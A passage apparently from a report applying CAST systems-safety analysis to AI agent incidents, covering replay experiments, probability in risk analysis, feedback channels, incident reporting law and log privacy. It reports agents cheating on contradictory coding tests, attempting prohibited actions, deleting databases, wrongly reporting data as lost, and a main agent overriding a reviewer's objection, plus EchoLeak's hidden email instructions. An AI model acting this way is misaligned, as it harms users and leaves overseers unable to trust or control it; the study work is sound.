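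Giving the agent a way to stop seems to help. In ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% once it could flag a task for a person. But the software must also carry out the request. The early Claude Opus 4.6 had a broken abort command, so its effective g was zero.

Bouke also audited 22 incident reports from 2025 and 2026 and found that the environment had allowed the effect in 20. The other two were experiments in which the effect could not leave the test environment. People mostly write incident reports when something has got through, so the 20 cases don't show that permissive environments are the main problem. The reports also rarely mention blocked attempts, so nobody can calculate b from them.

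Two test results that Bouke cites show what this omission can hide. In one, a model tried prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, so the environment let the attempts succeed in about half of those runs. In the other, a model tried in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. A report that gave only the 12% success rate would make the second model look fairly obedient, although it tried almost every time. This is another reason for companies to log failed tool calls. However, what an agent tries depends partly on what the environment offers and has already blocked, so these figures don't cleanly divide responsibility between the model and the environment.

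### Changing one step of a failed run

Wang and colleagues mostly change the environment and run the whole session again. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) instead changes a single action in a failed run. The agents do simulated office work for an online shop, such as refunding late deliveries or handling a product recall. A second model reads the failed run and names one step and one replacement action. Software restores everything to the moment before that step, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue. It repeats this five times, then does the same with the agent's original action as a placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

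The placebo is necessary because agents sometimes succeed on a second try. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that an agent tended to repeat, yet restarting at a random step with no correction led to success 27.7% of the time. If someone reruns a failed session with a new prompt and it succeeds, the rerun alone may explain the success.

Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, raised the success rate on 62 failures by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after adjustment for the number of comparisons. There were five failures that no model could repair, perhaps because they needed more than one correction.

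In one failed run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. Nine models each proposed a better email. With each of these emails, the agent succeeded in at least four of five continuations, compared with one of five with the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund one step earlier, and the agent then failed in all five continuations. It had succeeded in three of five when the refund was unchanged.

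A correction can work at a step other than the one where the trouble began. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, a correction at either step may let the run succeed. Canale and Soulis therefore don't claim to identify root causes, which suits CAST.

They also tested four of the models as live supervisors, which could replace one action but did not know whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol improved success by 45.2 points when it read the whole run and knew the outcome, but by only 30.6 points when it watched the same runs live. The other three showed no clear drop. The drop appeared in only one model, but it is a reason to be cautious about writing that a supervisor "should have" caught a mistake that is obvious in the log.

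### How far replication fits with CAST

The Replit replication supports one finding of the earlier reconstruction, that separate databases prevent this kind of loss, at least in the rebuilt environment. It can't explain why Replit let agents work on live data until its new design was ready, or why the agent had no information about the rollback feature. Those questions depend on conditions an experimenter can't recreate, such as the company's deadlines and staffing decisions.

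ROGUE-AI's focus on the cause closest to the agent's decision can also encourage the search for a single root cause, although its own results suggest that many failures have more than one. Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions, returned to the first harmful step in each, and let the model choose again with one thing changed each time. At least one change halved the harm in 118 sessions, and in 62 of those, two or more changes each halved it separately.

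The rebuilt incident also differs from the original. Replit's agent ran on a Claude model from 2025, whereas the replications used models from 2026. Reports seldom give the model version, the system prompt or the earlier conversation, so ROGUE-AI fills the gaps with neutral defaults. The builder's choices can change the result. When another model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, the two sets agreed in only 6 cases on whether the incident recurred. Twelve of the 108 replications never produced the harm. Most of the reports behind those twelve had left out what led up to the harmful command, so failing to reproduce the harm does not show that the reports were wrong.

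A developer can do better because it has the logs and can replay a run from its original context, as Anthropic did with its hacking incidents. In a CAST analysis of an agent failure, it seems best to draw the control structure first, use it to choose which conditions to vary, and then ask the developer to run the trials. The analyst can then record in the model's entry which version was tested, in what setting, and in how many of the total runs it caused the harm.

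### The dispute over probability

Leveson has long objected to putting probabilities into this kind of analysis. In *probabilistic risk assessment*, engineers assign a probability to each failure in a chain of events and combine them into an overall risk. Leveson describes an Air Force system with a relief valve and a backup. The assessment correctly found it unlikely that both valves would fail. But the first valve's indicator light had the same wiring flaw as the light at Three Mile Island, so the operator did not know that the valve was still shut and left the backup closed, and the system exploded. The assessment had ignored wiring errors because nobody could estimate their probability. If anyone had noticed the error, the right response would have been to fix it rather than estimate its probability.

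Multiplying probabilities also assumes that failures are independent. At the chemical plant in Bhopal, India, the same management decisions led to several safety devices being out of operation at the same time. This would have been an extraordinary coincidence if the failures had been independent. Kroll and colleagues likewise warn that multiplying small failure probabilities gives people a false sense of control.

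Leveson goes further in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, arguing that nobody can predict with any accuracy how likely an accident is. Past use is a poor guide because people start to use systems differently. In one case, a naval vessel entered service on the basis of an official risk assessment, while an STPA analysis went unused. The vessel collided with a submarine within two months. Leveson proposes rating the strength of the available controls instead of the likelihood of an accident.

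These are good objections to forecasting accidents, but a measured propensity describes the process that someone is trying to control, much as a stopping distance describes a car. Ordinary software with a design flaw will usually fail the same way under the same conditions, so an engineer can find the flaw and remove it. A language model's behavior can't be fixed by correcting a line of code, so the developer needs repeated tests to measure how far post-training has changed it.

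An operator needs the same information for its process model. The manager of the kitchenware shop believed that the refund bot always asked for a tracking number, because it had done so in all 50 test conversations. The tests only justified believing that this version skipped the question in no more than about 7% of such conversations, and they didn't justify any belief about the version that replaced it.

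Work on STAMP does not reject likelihood altogether, either. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a 2026 paper on MIT's STAMP website, recommends eliminating hazards or "significantly reducing their likelihood" through design rather than adding redundant parts. An operator that can remove an agent's delete function should do so instead of spending money to measure how often the agent would use it.

Leveson's objection again applies in full when someone multiplies propensities. If a model errs in 1% of cases and a monitor misses 1% of errors, the combined rate is 1 in 10,000 only if the two failures are independent. Anthropic's monitor was not independent of Mythos 5, because it read the model's mistaken reasoning.

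### A safety constraint with a rate in it

In the pharmacy example, the constraint was that the assistant must never recommend a dose above the safe maximum. That should remain the constraint for the product as a whole. But no test can show that a language model will never do something, so the pharmacy needs a second constraint for the model alone:

*The model may state an unsafe dose in at most 1 of every 10,000 answers about doses. The pharmacy must test each combination of model version and system prompt before using it, and withdraw the assistant if samples of real answers show a higher rate.*

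Suppose the assistant gives 200,000 answers a month about doses (all figures in this example are invented). The table shows how little a small test would establish, even if all its answers were safe.

| Test answers, all safe | Highest rate consistent with the test | Unsafe answers a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20% | 41,000 |
| 30 | 11% | 23,000 |
| 380 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 38,400 | 0.01% | 20 |

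Testing 38,400 answers is feasible here because software can check each dose against a list. The questions have to resemble those of real customers, including some with misspelled medicine names and some about doses for children. Otherwise, the measured rate will apply to a different setting.

Even a model that meets the limit could give 20 unsafe answers a month. That is far too many, so the pharmacy still needs software to check each dose before the answer reaches the customer. If this check misses 5% of unsafe doses, about one a month will get through. As many as 20 could get through if the check fails on the same unusual medicines as the model, so the pharmacy should test the check on the model's actual mistakes. The check should also block any answer that gives a dose for a medicine missing from the list, although some customers will then have to phone a pharmacist.

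## Comparison across incidents: feedback from deployment to the developer

The pharmacy's tests measure how its assistant handles the questions someone thought to include. For everything else, both the pharmacy and the developer that trained the model depend on feedback from real use.

### How news of harm travels

The delays in this table are rough estimates based on the cases.

| Channel | Usual delay | Bias | Who receives it first |
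|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Seconds | Favor pleasant answers, miss errors users can't spot | Usually the developer |
| A/B tests | Days or weeks | Favor whatever the test measures, often approval and use | Developer |
| Support complaints | Days to months | Come from people who notice a problem and persist | Operator |
| Conversation monitoring | Seconds for software, weeks for staff reading samples | Finds the subjects someone chose to look for | Whoever runs the monitoring |
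| Tool logs | Instant to record, sometimes months until someone reads them | Show actions but not the effect of words | Operator or tool supplier |
| Outside researchers | Weeks to years | Favor attacks and publishable results | Usually the developer |
| Journalists and public posts | Hours to months | Favor striking or funny failures | Everyone at once |
| Courts | Months to years | Favor severe harm and defendants who can pay | The parties, then the public |

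Complaints often stop at the operator. If ten pharmacies each receive one complaint about the same medicine, each may dismiss it as a fluke. The developer can see the pattern only if the pharmacies pass the complaints on.

An extra feedback channel helps most when its bias differs from those of the other channels. For example, OpenAI's ratings and A/B test for GPT-4o both mainly measured user approval.

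### The cases side by side

EchoLeak, one of the cases below, was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), Microsoft fixed the weakness after researchers reported it.

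In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

The table gives the earliest warning on public record for each case since 2022. "Ignored" includes warnings that someone considered and overruled.

| Case | First warning | Who received it | Time until action | State of the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Customer's screenshot | Customer-service staff | Error admitted in 3 days, payment ordered a year later | Ignored as regards the refund |
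| Raine | Moderation scores, if they existed then | OpenAI's software | No effective action known before the death | Ignored, or missing if the scores came later |
| Setzer | Lawsuit | Character Technologies | Not known | Cannot be judged |
| Grok, February and May 2025 | Users' posts | xAI | Hours in May, soon after complaints in February | Missing before release |
| GPT-4o | Expert testers | OpenAI's launch decision-makers | First fix 3 days after the release began | Ignored, while the A/B test misled |
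| Cursor's support bot | Customers comparing experiences online | Anysphere | Not known | Misleading, because the bot called a bug expected behavior |
| EchoLeak | Outside researchers | Microsoft | Not known | Worked |
| Grok, July 2025 | Users and staff | xAI | About 16 hours | Slow |
| Replit | Lemkin's complaints | Replit | Days after the deletion | Misleading, because the agent wrongly reported that the data was lost |
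| Grok, November 2025 | Users' posts | xAI | Not known | Cannot be judged |
| Cincinnati lab | Reviewing agent's objection | Head of the lab and main agent | Refused at once, installed six hours later | Ignored by the main agent |
| PocketOS | Forum post on a similar deletion, apparently earlier | Railway | No fix known before the loss | Possibly ignored |
| Hugging Face | Irregular activity in May | OpenAI | Not known, but the intrusion followed | Possibly ignored |
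| Anthropic's hacking tests | OpenAI's disclosure, which prompted a search | Anthropic | Up to seven months after the event | Slow |
| False police tip | Test logs | Anthropic | 72 days | Slow |
| Australian portal | Review of old runs | OpenAI | About 8 weeks to detect, 12 to notify | Slow |

Feedback was missing, misleading, slow or ignored in 13 of the 16 rows, counting the doubtful ones. Another analyst might sort the rows differently. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated the severity of harm in ten incidents. Their agreement was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

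### Is weak feedback a recurring cause?

The count would probably be high even if most AI products had good feedback, because when a company notices a fault early and fixes it, there is usually no incident to report. EchoLeak is in the table only because its discoverers published it. The table also omits harm that no feedback channel detected, and nobody can say how common such harm is.

The way people collect incidents also affects which patterns appear across them. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that a cluster of cases from Kosovo in the AI Incident Database came partly from a deliberate search of local news. A fair test of whether missing feedback contributes to losses would compare products that caused a loss with similar products that did not, and count how many in each group lacked a given form of feedback, such as a regular review of complaints. But companies without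 an incident have little reason to publish how they monitor their products.

CAST also requires analysts to look for flawed feedback, which biases them toward finding it, since after any loss they can easily name some information that would have helped. At the hospital that used the risk score, the lack of data on patients' outcomes is a convincing flaw because staff needed that data to do their jobs, whether or not anyone had been harmed.

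Hindsight also makes a warning look clearer than it was. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the April update, but nobody outside the company knows how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they had doubts about every release, managers would have learned little from their doubts about this one. An investigator should therefore also ask for the warnings about updates that turned out well.

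In some cases, faster feedback could not have prevented the loss. The PocketOS agent, for example, deleted the database in nine seconds. But Grok's July posts continued for hours, and a quicker response would have prevented many of them. The evidence that weak feedback lets harm continue or recur is therefore stronger than the evidence that it starts the harm.

In six rows, a warning reached someone, or may have, but did not prevent or remedy the harm. More monitoring would have helped little in these cases unless someone also had the authority and a reason to act. The Hugging Face case is the hardest to judge. Mission Local reports that OpenAI gave outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research an 18-day window, from June 26 to July 13. The investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. Their report therefore can't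 settle whether OpenAI should have stopped the runs in May.

### The records an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

- *System factors* are choices made in building the agent, such as its training data, learning methods, system prompt and *scaffolding*, the ordinary code that connects the model to users and tools.
- *Contextual factors* come from a particular use, such as a vague task, a tool with too much access or a web page with hidden instructions.
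- *Cognitive errors* are visible faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term does not imply that the agent thinks as a person does.

In their account, system and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which come just before the incident. For EchoLeak, the system factor was scaffolding that failed to filter the malicious input, and the contextual factor was the email. The cognitive error may have been that Copilot mistook the hidden command for the user's request, or that it identified the command as malicious and followed it anyway. Outsiders can't tell which without Microsoft's logs.

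The researchers list the records that would help to test such explanations. The last column matches them with questions from CAST.

| Kind | Record | CAST question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System prompts | What had the developer and operator instructed? |
| | User prompts | What did the user request or approve? |
| | Outside information the model received | Was its feedback false, or did it contain commands? |
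| | Scaffolding logs | Which filters and permissions acted, and on what? |
| | Written reasoning | What did the model's process model appear to be? |
| | Replies and actions | Which unsafe control actions occurred? |
| | Times and identifiers | In what order did the proximate events happen? |
| System | Documentation and change logs | What had changed since the last test? |
| | Scaffolding code and other internal files | Which controls existed in practice? |
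| | Version and settings, access to the model | How often does the behavior recur, and does a fix reduce it? |
| Tools | Name, version and possible actions | What could the agent control? |
| | Instructions for use | Did the agent have correct information about the tool? |
| | Access requirements and credentials | Who gave the agent its authority? |
| | Stored data and state before and after | What was the real state of the controlled process? |
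| | Errors and limitations | Did the tool's feedback show that something was wrong? |

The first report of an incident should contain only some of this information. Ezell and colleagues would include the exact model and system version, basic facts about the tools, and logs with sensitive details removed. The company would keep the complete logs and give them to investigators on request. Even with the complete logs, investigators should not take the model's written reasoning at face value.

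The list omits much of what a CAST analysis needs. It would show that OpenAI had changed its reward signals, but not who weighed the testers' doubts or what deadline those people faced. The paper describes an aviation scheme with separate levels for supervision and organizational influences, but its own three groups go no further than design choices. A company that wants to learn from an incident should also keep its test reports, launch decisions and written objections, and record who received them.

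### Incident reporting in late 2026

Two public databases are useful for finding earlier cases like the one under investigation, but neither systematically collects logs or system details. The AI Incident Database held 6,173 reports by May 2026 (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*) and added 148 incidents between May and July. The OECD's monitor lists about 19,000 incidents and hazards, which it finds through news articles.

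Incident counts alone cannot show whether AI is getting safer. McGregor draws a comparison with road safety, where a rise in crashes may only mean that people are driving more. Calculating a rate requires a measure of use, such as the number of tasks agents attempted, and developers hold most of those figures. McGregor also notes that records of accidents and malfunctions are politically difficult to collect because they can be used as evidence in product-liability cases.

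*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that there was still no agreed definition of an AI incident in July 2025. NIST, the US standards agency, held a workshop on the subject on May 14, 2026. In *AI Incident Management*, presented there, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed dividing incidents into attacks on an AI system and harm from its misuse or malfunction. NIST plans separate guidance for each.

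The second category fills a gap in federal definitions. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the existing definitions do not fit an authorized agent that causes harm. The PocketOS agent, for example, used a valid token, and no intruder was involved.

In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Turri (2026) proposed a mandatory federal repository and a channel for engineers to report failures anonymously. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned against deadlines too short for thorough analysis in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). A law could require a brief notice at once and a full report later, which would leave time for analysis and still prevent a delay like OpenAI's in the Australian case.

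California's SB 53 already requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). If someone could soon die or be badly hurt, the deadline is 24 hours. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, and the office will publish anonymized summaries from 2027.

Few incidents qualify for mandatory reporting. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the four categories require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit it. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

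A state official told lawmakers in August that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The emergency office says that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That limit is reasonable for a law about catastrophes, but this intrusion was the kind of early warning that could help prevent one. Also in August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, also called on the state to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

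The state might not learn much even from a reportable incident, because the report has to include little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers and to ask how a company detected the problem, how long that took and whether similar incidents had happened before.

The European Union requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents. A 2025 draft of its code of practice asked them for a chain of events and a "root cause analysis", but didn't explain how to do one. A company could satisfy this request by naming a single cause, which CAST is designed to avoid.

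The EU's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, is not yet in force. AKOS, Slovenia's regulator, confirms on its page *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the high-risk rules will start in December 2027 for one group of systems and up to a year later for the rest. The EU's AI Office will supervise products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model and will receive serious incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

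### Monitoring and privacy

The records that would explain an incident may also contain a user's medical history, passwords or private thoughts. Keeping them creates a new hazard, because an intruder or a curious employee could read them, but deleting them quickly can make an investigation impossible.

Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 policy of keeping business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detects a rule violation. Jake Moffatt sent Air Canada the screenshot 86 days after using the chatbot. Anthropic and OpenAI also took more than 30 days to find the false police tip and the Australian intrusion. Under a strict 30-day limit, all three companies would have deleted their logs before learning of the incidents. Some business customers have agreements that the developer will store nothing, so an investigation would depend on the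 customer's own logs.

The researchers suggest a limited storage period by default, and a longer one when an investigation begins or when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases. A complaint should also stop the deletion of the conversation it concerns. OpenAI already lets users attach a conversation's identifier to a complaint, so its staff can find that conversation without searching through others.

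A company that deploys an agent can often keep the log of its actions and delete the conversation. The kitchenware shop, for example, can compare refunds with returns without reading the messages. This doesn't work when the harm lies in the conversation, as the Raine family alleges. Monitoring then requires software, and sometimes people, to examine what someone has written in distress. As with parental alerts, users who know this may confide less. Developers should tell users what triggers a human review and who will see the conversation, and measure whether people stop asking for help.
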